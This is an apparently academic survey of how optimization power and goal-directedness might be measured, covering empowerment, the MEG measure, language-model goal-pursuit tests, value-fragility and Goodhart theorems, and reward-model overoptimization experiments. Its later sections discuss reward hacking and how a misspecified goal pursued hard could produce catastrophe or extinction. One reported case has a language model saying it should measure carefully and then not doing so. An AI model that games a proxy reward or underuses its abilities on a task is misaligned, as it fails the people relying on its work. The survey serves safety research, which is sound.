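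Tarsney's exception is near-absolute power. Almost any agent would prefer being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, unless it had to give up a great deal to gain that power or was already doing very well. Similarly, a system that surpassed all others on all five dimensions would be the strongest optimizer however we weighted them. Existing systems tend to have mixed profiles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes AI systems by such profiles, and rates the Go-playing program AlphaGo as intermediate in autonomy but low in generality.

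We can always combine several dimensions into one number by choosing weights. *Universal Intelligence* scores an agent by its performance across all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. But someone who cares more about curing diseases than winning simple games has reason to choose other weights. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that what counts as AI capability depends on the measurement operations and scales we choose.

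*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gets further by starting from a quantity with a natural scale, unlike utility, whose zero and unit are arbitrary. It measures a person's power by how well they can attain each possible goal, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (with certainty). It derives its formula from six axioms, one of which treats all goals alike. The formula raises each ability to an exponent greater than 1 and adds up the results.

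But the axioms don't fix the exponent, and its value can change who ranks as more powerful. For example, one person might be able to attain one goal with certainty, while another has an even chance of attaining each of three goals. The second person has more power if the exponent is 1.5 (1.06 to 1), but less if it is 2 (0.75 to 1).

### Different types of optimizer

Weights can't help if two systems can't be measured on a common scale even along a single dimension. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that people use the word "optimizer" for two different types of process. A selection process generates candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best. Natural selection and a program that tries thousands of designs both work this way. A control process, such as a thermostat or a guided missile, gets only one attempt, and everything it does affects what it can do next.

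We can measure selection by comparing the result with a random candidate from the same set. A controller follows only one path, so its target is small only relative to the other paths it might have taken, and someone has to decide which paths those were.

During a game, a chess engine is a controller, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possibilities. We can therefore measure either how good its moves are according to its own evaluation of the position, or how well it does against a real opponent. An engine with a bad evaluation could do very well on the first measure and still lose every game.

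Two selection processes can also be hard to compare. Suppose one program searches a small region of possible designs in fine detail and returns the best of a million candidates. Another samples the whole range coarsely and returns the best of a hundred. If we score each program against its own candidates, the first gets 19.9 bits and the second 6.6, even if the second program's design is much better.

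Scoring both programs against the same set of designs would rank them correctly. We can do this when they are working on the same problem, but not for optimizers of different types. Training a neural network narrows down its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, while a thermostat narrows down the temperature of a room. We can express both kinds of narrowing in bits, but we measure one over possible network settings and the other over possible temperatures. To measure both over the same set, we would need a baseline distribution over the possible states of the whole world, and nobody has one.

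## Can optimization be measured without knowing the goal it serves?

Most of the formulas so far need a ranking of outcomes or a utility function, and often nobody can supply one. The developers of a language model know what they trained it to do, but not whether it ended up pursuing something else. For any behavior, we can invent a goal that it serves perfectly, which makes it hard to work out the goal from the system's behavior and then measure how strongly the system pursues it.

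If we may choose the goal after seeing the outcome, everything counts as a superb optimizer. Suppose someone shuffles a pack of 52 cards and we then rank that exact order above all others. The improbability measure gives the shuffle 226 bits, compared with 19.9 bits for a one-in-a-million chess result. Similarly, a stone in a field gets a perfect score if the goal is for it to lie exactly where it is. MacDermott and colleagues note that any measure of goal-directedness needs some way to avoid this problem.

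One proposed remedy is to penalize complicated goals by subtracting the length of the goal's description from the score. If the goal is one particular shuffled order of a pack of cards, reaching it scores about 226 bits, but describing the order also takes about 226 bits, so nothing is left. A pack sorted by suit and rank keeps most of its 226 bits because that order has a short description. But the length of a description depends on the language. In a language with a single word for the shuffled order, the shuffle would keep its high score too, so somebody has to choose the language before seeing the cards.

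### Counting every change

The simplest measure of optimization that doesn't require a goal is how far a process moves the world from its baseline, in any direction. KL divergence measures this, but it counts pointless changes as well as useful ones.

Suppose a room has a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and ten coins that are each equally likely to show heads or tails. One machine turns the lamp on and leaves the coins alone, which is 1 bit of change. Another leaves the lamp alone and turns every coin heads up, which is 10 bits. If people want light and don't care about the coins, the second machine has done nothing useful for them, yet it gets ten times the score. The least-disturbance measure would exclude the changes to the coins, but it needs a utility function to identify them as irrelevant.

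Destructive events can also score highly. A tornado that flattens a town scores 19.9 bits if the town had a one-in-a-million chance of being flattened that day, while a builder who repairs a roof scores 3.3 bits if the roof had a one-in-ten chance of being repaired anyway.

Whoever uses this approach still has to choose a baseline and decide which features of the world to record. If we record only the lamp, the machine that turned the coins scores zero bits instead of 10. Deciding that the coins don't matter is a judgment about goals, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

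### Counting what an agent could do

Another approach is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 as an attempt to measure how prepared an agent is by looking at its options, without listing the goals they might serve. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) begin *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, because it helps to be prepared.

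The idea is to treat the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by acting and receives it later through its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the largest amount of information that could get through:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later sensor reading, and p(a) is the probability of choosing action a. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the reading.

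Suppose an agent has one button for turning a lamp on and another for turning it off. If the buttons always work, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If they work 90% of the time and have the opposite effect the other 10%, the agent has 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickers at random whichever button the agent presses, the agent has no empowerment, however much the lamp changes.

When nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. A robot on a grid that can stay put or move north, south, east or west can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is 2.3 bits. In a dead end it can reach only two squares, which gives 1 bit. Five steps in open space allow 3,125 sequences of moves, but these lead to only 61 squares, which gives 5.9 bits.

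Empowerment measures what an agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. A robot standing idle in the middle of a room has as much empowerment as one in the same spot that is about to fetch something. Empowerment therefore doesn't measure how hard a system is optimizing. It could still help in assessing worries about what a system might be able to do, if the options it counts are ones that matter.

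Often they aren't. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a person with four possible goals and three steps in which to act. A robot assistant chooses between two interfaces for the person:

- A board of seven useless switches, which also blocks all four goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
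- An interface that freezes the switches but lets the person reach any goal. The person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none of them, so there are 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits.

An assistant that maximized the person's empowerment would choose the useless switches. We can make the gap as large as we like by adding more switches or steps.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so any influence could be useful. Even in these environments, empowerment and a measure of how reliably the person could attain goals ranked pairs of situations the same way only about 79% of the time.

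The agent's sensors can be set to ignore the useless switches. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this into the definition, with a sensor that selects which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. But choosing the sensor is much like choosing the goals. Someone must also decide how far ahead to look and how finely to distinguish states. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose reporting empowerment per joule, and caution that such choices make the figures relative to a benchmark rather than universal.

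### Why power gives only a partial ranking

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count attainable goals instead of reachable states. They raise the person's chance of attaining each goal to an exponent, add up the results as in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, and take the base-2 logarithm of the sum. Someone who can attain any of eight goals with certainty has 3 bits of power. The measure doesn't require knowing which goal the person has, but someone has to supply the list of possible goals, the exponent, and assumptions about how rationally the person acts.

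Applying the measures to the two positions in Tarsney's proof shows that the list matters a great deal. In the first position, which we can call the veto, the agent can rule out any one of four outcomes. In the second, the boost, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half. The table uses an exponent of 2 and assumes that the agent acts optimally.

| Measure | Veto | Boost | More power |
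|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.42 bits | 0.21 bits | Veto |
| Average control over events | 0.65 | 0.65 | Equal |
| Attainable goals, where each goal is to get one particular outcome | −1.17 bits | 0 bits | Boost |
| Attainable goals, where each goal is to avoid one particular outcome | 2 bits | 1.47 bits | Veto |

Tarsney considers and rejects a measure called average control over events. An event is any set of outcomes. The measure is the average, over all events, of the highest probability the agent could give each one. In this case, the two positions have exactly the same average.

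The last two rows use the same formula with different lists of goals, and they give different answers about which position is more powerful. Changing the exponent wouldn't change this, because the boost is always better for getting a particular outcome and the veto is always better for avoiding one.

A different formula wouldn't solve the problem either. Tarsney's proof assumes only three things about what we know of an agent's goals: we have no reason to expect the agent to favor one outcome over another, we can't rule out any set of values, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. These assumptions leave open whether most agents mainly want to avoid one outcome or to get one. Whichever position a formula ranks higher, most agents could still choose the other. Ranking the positions equally also fails, because it wrongly predicts that agents will choose each about equally often.

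Some comparisons between positions don't depend on the agent's goals. If a position lets an agent slightly improve on anything it could do before, any agent that isn't indifferent will prefer that position and even accept some small risk to reach it. Tarsney suggests that extra money, energy or computing power may come close to providing this kind of improvement. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so this kind of comparison seldom applies.

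### Inferring the goal and the strength of pursuit together

MacDermott and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behavior. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a goal than by assuming that it acts at random:

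MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(action | situation) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. U is the supposed utility function, k is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over all the decisions the system makes. E is the average over the actions that π produces.

The policies π′ model how something pursuing U might behave. There is one for each level of expected utility that a system could achieve, and it is the most random policy that achieves that level. For a single decision, the policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of β times the action's expected utility. The number β represents how strongly the policy pursues U. When β is zero, the policy acts at random, and as β grows, it chooses the best action more reliably. MEG uses the β whose policy best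 predicts the system's behavior.

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side, and it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse assigns 80% probability to it going toward the cheese. The model's average log-probability for the mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. It also scores 1 bit on the improbability measure, because a mouse moving at random would do as well half the time.

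Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change these scores, since halving β gives the same model. A system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores the same 1 bit as one that always finds it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could give such a mouse a negative score, but they leave the sign out for simplicity.

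The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. A mouse that always chooses correctly scores 1 bit for one choice between two paths, 2 bits for one choice among four, and 10 bits for ten choices between two. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the system is pursuing the goal, and a longer record provides more evidence. The higher score doesn't show that the mouse with ten choices wants the cheese more or is better at getting it.

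If we don't know the goal, we can calculate MEG for every utility function in some class and take the highest score. If the mouse's utility depends only on whether it gets the cheese, there are three possibilities: it wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care. We might suspect that a system that recommends online content is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in what way. We could then consider every utility function that depends on those preferences.

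Invented goals could come back if the class includes utility functions over the system's own actions, because every policy without randomness would then get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining utility over other variables, such as the places an agent visits. They warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would not be very insightful.

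"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tests its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a corner while wind pushes it toward a cliff. The paper calculates MEG both for the environment's actual reward and for the best-fitting utility function that a small neural network could find.

In one experiment, the agent acted at random some fraction of the time. At 10% random actions, it scored 2.4 measured against the actual reward and 26.1 against the inferred one. The scores fell as the agent became more random, as they should, to 0.2 and 2.9 at 50% and close to zero at 90%. But at 10%, the inferred reward predicted the agent's behavior much better than the reward it was really pursuing.

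In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, but the goal region grew from one square to four. The score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies do well when the target is larger. The inferred score started at 34.3 and ended at 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares explained its behavior better than the actual reward did. If the network could represent the actual reward, the inferred score should have started at 37.8 or higher, but the search can miss the best utility function, so in general it gives only a lower bound.

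The number therefore depends on which variables and utility functions the researchers consider and how they divide behavior into decisions and options. It also depends on where the agent spends its time, so two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes them to different parts of the environment. But if an agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state of the world, it must score at least as high for tomorrow as for next week, so researchers choosing variables needn't look arbitrarily far ahead to find signs of a goal.

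Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Some of their examples are unconvincing. For example, they object that in a maze with no cheese, every way of moving is equally directed toward cheese. MEG gives them all a score of zero, which seems right.

Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win quickly. The same behavior often fits all of these, and which goals we compare depends on which candidates we list. They also point out that when there is a second mouse, a mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell.

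Rajcic and Søgaard say that such a measure indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. MacDermott and colleagues hold a similar view of their own measure, MEG, which they say measures the evidence a chosen set of variables provides. Researchers who agree on the variables and candidate goals can still compare systems, but the comparison holds only for those choices.

### Measuring pursuit in language models

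Two studies of language models avoid inferring the goal by stating it in the prompt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

If random choices produced towers averaging 15 cm and full use of a model's abilities would produce towers averaging 18 cm, the model would score two thirds for towers averaging 17 cm.

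To estimate a model's full ability, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. The researchers first tested how accurately it could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated how well it would build if it always measured that carefully.

The tests, run in spring 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something more general than skill at one puzzle.

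A weak model can get a perfect score by making full use of its limited abilities, so the score doesn't measure how much a system can change the world. The score also depends on how the researchers divide up the task. And a low score doesn't show that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures each block only once may be neglecting the tower in order to finish quickly.

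Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar ambiguity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square in a maze. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The moves alone don't show whether the key distracted the model from its assigned goal or the model had a weak second goal of collecting keys.

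The researchers therefore also trained small classifiers to read the model's internal activity. With these they recovered a rough map of where the model placed itself and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. Such evidence can help distinguish a model that has lost track of the goal from one that is heading somewhere else. But the researchers still chose what to look for, and a classifier trained to find the goal square wouldn't reveal a goal that nobody had thought of.

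## What do arguments that strong optimization is dangerous need to measure?

According to the best-known argument that strong optimization is dangerous, a system that pursues a slightly wrong goal hard enough will ruin most of what people value. This idea is called value fragility, after Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless detailed human values shape it. In one of his examples, a powerful AI that shares every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

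The argument refers to optimization power when it uses the words "hard enough". These words matter little if a goal has nothing to do with human values, since even a modest effort to make paper clips produces almost nothing that people care about. But the argument also has to cover goals that are nearly right, such as those of an assistant with a slightly mistaken idea of helpfulness. In ordinary situations, this assistant would behave much like a good one, so the argument has to explain why stronger optimization would make the two behave differently.

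### Why a nearly right goal would fail

In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers an explanation of why strong optimization for a slightly wrong goal could be dangerous. Within a limited range of options, those that score well on the wrong goal also tend to be good. Extreme optimization searches a much larger range, where this correlation may weaken or disappear. If it disappears, we should expect the top-scoring option to be about as good as a random one. Anyone who thinks a random arrangement of matter would be worthless should then expect a worthless result.

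Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track for several stops and then head for opposite ends of the map. The theories give the same answer about stealing from the poor but very different answers about which universe would be best.

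In this argument, strong optimization means searching far from familiar options, but the improbability measure doesn't capture how far a search goes. The program that returned the best of a million designs from a small region scored higher on that measure than the one that returned the best of a hundred from the whole range, but the second program is more likely to find a design for which the two goals conflict.

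Searching further doesn't always do harm. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* treats a proxy as the sum of true utility and an independent random error. If very large errors are common enough compared with very high true utilities, the highest scores come mostly from error. If large errors are rare enough, this doesn't happen, however high the score. One reviewer found the independence assumption implausible, because people usually worry that a proxy will work in familiar situations and fail in unfamiliar ones. On either view, the outcome depends on the proxy's errors, so we can't predict it by measuring only the optimizer.

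### A model with a dial

Cross and colleagues make the fragility argument precise using a number k, which sets the amount of optimizing power. When k is zero, optimization changes nothing. As k grows without limit, probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. Their definition of an optimizer also requires that raising k never lowers the expected value of the agent's goal, and that this value approaches the best available as k grows.

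These conditions fix the order of the settings but not the spacing between them. If we relabel every setting with its square, so that 10 becomes 100 and 50 becomes 2,500, the result is still an optimizer by this definition. In Stevens's terms, k is only an ordinal scale.

An agent's value function counts as catastrophic if expected human value falls to its minimum as k grows, for every starting distribution and every optimizer. The question is whether such a function could pass an alignment test. In the simplest version, the world has finitely many states, people and the agent each assign every state a value from 0 to 1, and the test limits the share of states on which they disagree.

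Suppose people value some states more than others but consider none perfect (worth 1). Then a catastrophic value function can pass the test if and only if the test tolerates disagreement about at least one state. Copying the human values and changing the worst state's value to 1 produces such a function. The agent then values that state above all others, so every optimizer ends up there as k grows. A test that tolerated no disagreement would pass only an exact copy of human values.

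The railway junction has four settings, so a test that tolerates 25% disagreement can pass the agent that values the crash at 1.0. Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. With 20 switches, the researchers would have to get the disagreement rate below one in a million to rule out such an agent.

The requirement is looser if people consider some states perfect. A catastrophic value function then has to undervalue all of those states as well, or the agent might settle on one of them. If 20 of 100 states are perfect and people don't value all the others equally, such a function can pass only if the test tolerates at least 21 errors.

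In a world that varies continuously, some catastrophic function passes the test no matter how strict it is. Such a function can match human values almost everywhere and rise to a thin spike at the worst state. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, an informal account of the same research, notes that limiting the largest disagreement between the function and human values at any state would rule out the worst cases, but argues that nobody could enforce this limit because a tiny local change can create a large disagreement.

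The other result concerns an agent that cares about everything people care about but makes different trade-offs. For example, a restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Some value functions that increase with both are still highest when the AI serves as many meals as possible and gives up on satisfaction entirely.

All these results show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Suppose training instead raises the value of one randomly chosen setting at the junction to 1.0. A quarter of the time this leads to a crash, and a quarter of the time it is harmless because the agent overvalues the setting that people like best. The average human value in the limit is 0.5, the same as for a random setting, as we would expect from Carlsmith's argument.

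To calculate the real probability of a catastrophe, we would need to know how likely training is to produce each value function. Cross and colleagues consider the assumption that simpler functions are more likely. But simplicity depends on the choice of language, as it did for the shuffled pack of cards, and that choice can make the probability of a catastrophe arbitrarily high or low.

### The same setting on different optimizers

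The earlier figures for the railway junction came from exponential weighting, which shifts probability gradually toward the states the agent values more. Cross and colleagues mention another kind of optimizer that puts all the probability on the agent's favorite state as soon as k is above zero. The table gives the expected human value at the junction for both optimizers, starting from equal probabilities. It also includes an agent that values the crash at 0.91, just above the 0.9 it gives to letting both trains go straight.

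| k | Exponential weighting, crash valued at 1.0 | Exponential weighting, crash valued at 0.91 | Jump to the favorite, either value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.006 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 500 | Almost 0 | 0.006 | 0 |

The optimizer that jumps does more damage at k = 0.001 than exponential weighting does at k = 50. We can therefore use k to compare two settings of the same kind of optimizer, but not to compare different kinds.

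The theorem still holds because it concerns only what happens as k grows without limit, and both optimizers end in the crash. But optimizers can differ even in the limit when an agent has more than one favorite outcome. Suppose that people and the agent both value letting the trains go straight at 1.0, and the agent also values the crash at 1.0. Exponential weighting then approaches an even split between the two outcomes, which gives a human value of 0.5, while an optimizer that jumps gets either 1 or 0. Cross and colleagues don't count this value function as catastrophic, because their definition requires every optimizer to produce the worst result.

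If we compare optimizers by how well they do on the proxy instead, equal scores can still mean very different amounts of harm. At k = 10, exponential weighting gives the agent an expected proxy value of 0.9625 and leaves people with 0.26. A process that mixed the crash with the setting people like best could get the same proxy score and leave people with 0.34, while one that mixed the crash with the setting people value at 0.4 could get that score and leave them with only 0.025.

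*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares three kinds of optimizer in a small mathematical model of a system that produces outputs. The first shifts probability freely among the outputs, which is a simplified model of training. The second is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. The third can adjust only one parameter within limits, which is similar to changing a prompt.

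The true reward starts at 0.31. With a proxy that overrates rare, bad outputs, the results are:

- Shifting probability freely raises the true reward to 0.67, but it later falls to 0.40.
- Best-of-n sampling raises it to 0.68, but it then falls toward 0.10.
- The limited adjustment ends at 0.60.

The limited adjustment looks safest with the first proxy, but not with a second one that overrates an already common output. The limited adjustment can easily reach that output, and the true reward then falls to 0.04. We therefore need to know where the proxy's errors lie before we can rank the three kinds of optimizer by how dangerous they are.

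### How much a designer would have to specify

The first theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assumes an agent that knows its environment and maximizes its proxy perfectly, so it needs no scale of optimization power. The theorem concerns how much information the proxy must carry about what people want.

The paper defines catastrophe using two benchmarks. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably just fall over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. A result is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set somewhere between these two levels. Theorem 1 then gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy requires:

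I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂. V† is the safety threshold. V̄ is the expected true reward from maximizing the best goal someone could choose knowing nothing about people's preferences or the environment, and σ is the standard deviation of that reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins whose chances of heads are the two numbers in parentheses.

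An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if the agent tried, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The number p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and the paper calls 1/p the attainability factor.

The paper illustrates the theorem with a toy case, and we can add numbers to it. Suppose each outcome has a 1% chance of being safe and a 0.1% chance of being attainable. The agent will learn which outcomes are attainable, but the designer has to fix the proxy before anyone knows which they are. The designer wants the result to be safe at least half the time.

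We can picture the outcomes as sorted at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so a safe outcome must have the highest score in about half of the groups. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.3 bits of information per group. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the proxy needs at least 2,300 bits in total. If each outcome had a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the total would be at least 2.3 million bits.

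These bits measure how much information the goal contains about human preferences, not how strongly the agent optimizes. Giving the agent more power can reduce the number of bits required. If the agent could bring about any outcome, the attainability factor would be 1, and the designer could name one safe outcome. If 1% of outcomes were safe, naming one would take about 6.6 bits. The difficulty arises because the designer must provide for many possible situations in advance, while the agent has to deal with only the one it is in.

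The paper argues that the requirement is prohibitive, using the example of a coding agent that maintains software for an energy grid. In this example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to describe. A contingency plan might need to include millions or billions of outcomes, which would take millions or billions of terabytes to describe.

This estimate is probably much too high. The designer needs only enough information to find a safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of it. If one record in a million is safe, finding one takes about 20 bits, however long the record is. Covering a billion contingencies would then take about 2.5 gigabytes, which is a lot but not prohibitive. The requirement becomes astronomical only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare or contingencies extraordinarily numerous, and the theorem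 doesn't show that either is true.

The assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent is also open to challenge. Under this assumption, an agent that learns people would hate one blackout learns nothing about whether they would hate another. The paper acknowledges this limitation and partly relaxes the assumption in Theorem 2, which sorts outcomes into known classes. Outcomes in the same class have the same reward, but the rewards of different classes are still independent. The attainability factor now depends on the chance of reaching some outcome in a class.

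The paper argues that this is unlikely to help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. If they always are, the chance of reaching a class is no higher than the chance of reaching one of its members. But suppose a class has 3 million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them 95% of the time, and the attainability factor falls from a million to about 1.05. Very large classes seem realistic, since an operator who cares mainly about keeping the lights on would accept a huge variety of logs. The theorem doesn't settle whether the members of such classes are attainable together, which is an empirical question.

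The theorem also assumes that the designer specifies the goal only once. The paper suggests that the agent could instead keep learning what people want, which would reduce the information needed at the start.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a similar model but sets separate budgets for how far the agent's policy may move from its starting point and how much preference data the agent receives. This keeps the strength of optimization separate from the quality of the goal.

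### Eventual harm and how much is too much

Whether a wrong goal eventually leads to disaster is a separate question from how much optimization it takes. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, draw this distinction for the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. It could be true even if nobody ever built a system powerful enough to pursue a goal that far.

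They also list conditions that a model must meet to help us evaluate the usual argument for the hypothesis. For example, the agent must be able to take apart almost anything in its environment, and any restrictions on the agent must be part of that environment, or it must have some other way around them. The railway junction is much too simple to meet these conditions, since the agent can only set two switches. The example illustrates the logic of a limit argument but is not evidence that real AI systems would behave this way.

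A limit argument can be made with very little measurement. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth examines a model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the features that people value. Resources are limited, so fully maximizing the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum. Neth adds a condition called Actual Balance, which requires that at least one omitted feature is now above its minimum and that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

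This argument requires only a ranking of states, and it treats optimization as a sequence of states that approaches the proxy's maximum. Neth's graph has "optimization power" on its horizontal axis, but the model contains no such variable. Neth points out that we can't say how quickly the harm occurs without further assumptions.

One of Neth's examples shows what a threshold would require. Suppose true utility is happiness plus beauty, and limited resources mean that 2^happiness + 2^beauty can't exceed 20. The proxy counts only happiness. We start with 3 of each, for a total of 6, and raise happiness without reducing beauty until the resources run out. This raises happiness to 3.58 and the total to 6.58.

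Any further happiness has to come at the expense of beauty, so more optimization starts to do harm once happiness passes 3.58. The total falls back to its starting value of 6 when happiness reaches 4, and beyond that the result is worse than doing nothing. The total ends at 4.25, when no beauty is left. If we had started with 2 of each, for a total of 4, even maximizing the proxy completely would have been an improvement.

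Both thresholds are amounts of happiness, and they apply only to this path from this starting point. An optimizer that went straight to the maximum would never pass through them.

The railway junction shows that a single threshold may not exist even for one kind of optimizer. When the agent values the crash at 0.91 instead of 1.0, exponential weighting needs a k of 500 instead of 50 to bring human value down to 0.006. The required k grows without limit as the crash's value falls toward 0.9. So although every agent that values the crash most is dangerous at some k, no single k is dangerous for all of them. Even if every wrong goal becomes disastrous with enough optimization, there may be no level of optimization above which every wrong goal is disastrous.

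*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "hacking threshold" for the point where more optimization starts to reduce the true reward. It proves that there is at most one turning point for certain families of methods under certain conditions. Developers using such a method could then increase its parameter until results got worse and know that they had found the best setting.

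Without such conditions, the expected true value can change direction more than once as optimization increases. Suppose four outcomes have proxy scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true values of 0, 1, 0 and 1, and each is far less likely at the start than the one before. As exponential weighting toward higher proxy scores gets stronger, most of the probability shifts to each outcome in turn, so the expected true value rises, falls and rises again. Someone who stopped at the first decline would miss the second improvement. Seeing only the second rise might lead someone to conclude that more optimization was always better.

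When a threshold exists, developers can find it by experiment for a particular proxy, starting point and method. To use the same number for other systems, they would need a calibrated unit, in which equal amounts of optimization meant similar amounts of danger. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from a top fraction of actions. Their theorems give designers a reason to set a limit, but designers can't use them to decide where to set it.

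## What have experiments shown when they measured how hard a model was optimized?

Researchers look for the point where more optimization starts to do harm by raising a model's proxy score in stages and checking the true quality of its answers at each stage. Quality usually rises at first, then levels off or falls. For any one method of optimization, the results form a smooth curve when plotted against KL divergence, but another method can produce quite different results at the same divergence.

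Most of these experiments use two standard ways of improving a chatbot's answers. For both, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer and serves as the proxy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the highest-scoring of n answers.

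### A gold model in place of people

The founding study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the language model's answers had improved.

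This setup measures only the harm from replacing the gold model with a proxy, not any gap between the ratings and what people want. The paper's first author, posting online as leogao, thought that gap plausibly made up most of the difficulty of giving an AI the right objective.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, in nats, between the original model and the optimized one. The gold score, counted from where the original model started, followed one curve for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

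best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The researchers fitted α and β separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how soon it turns down.

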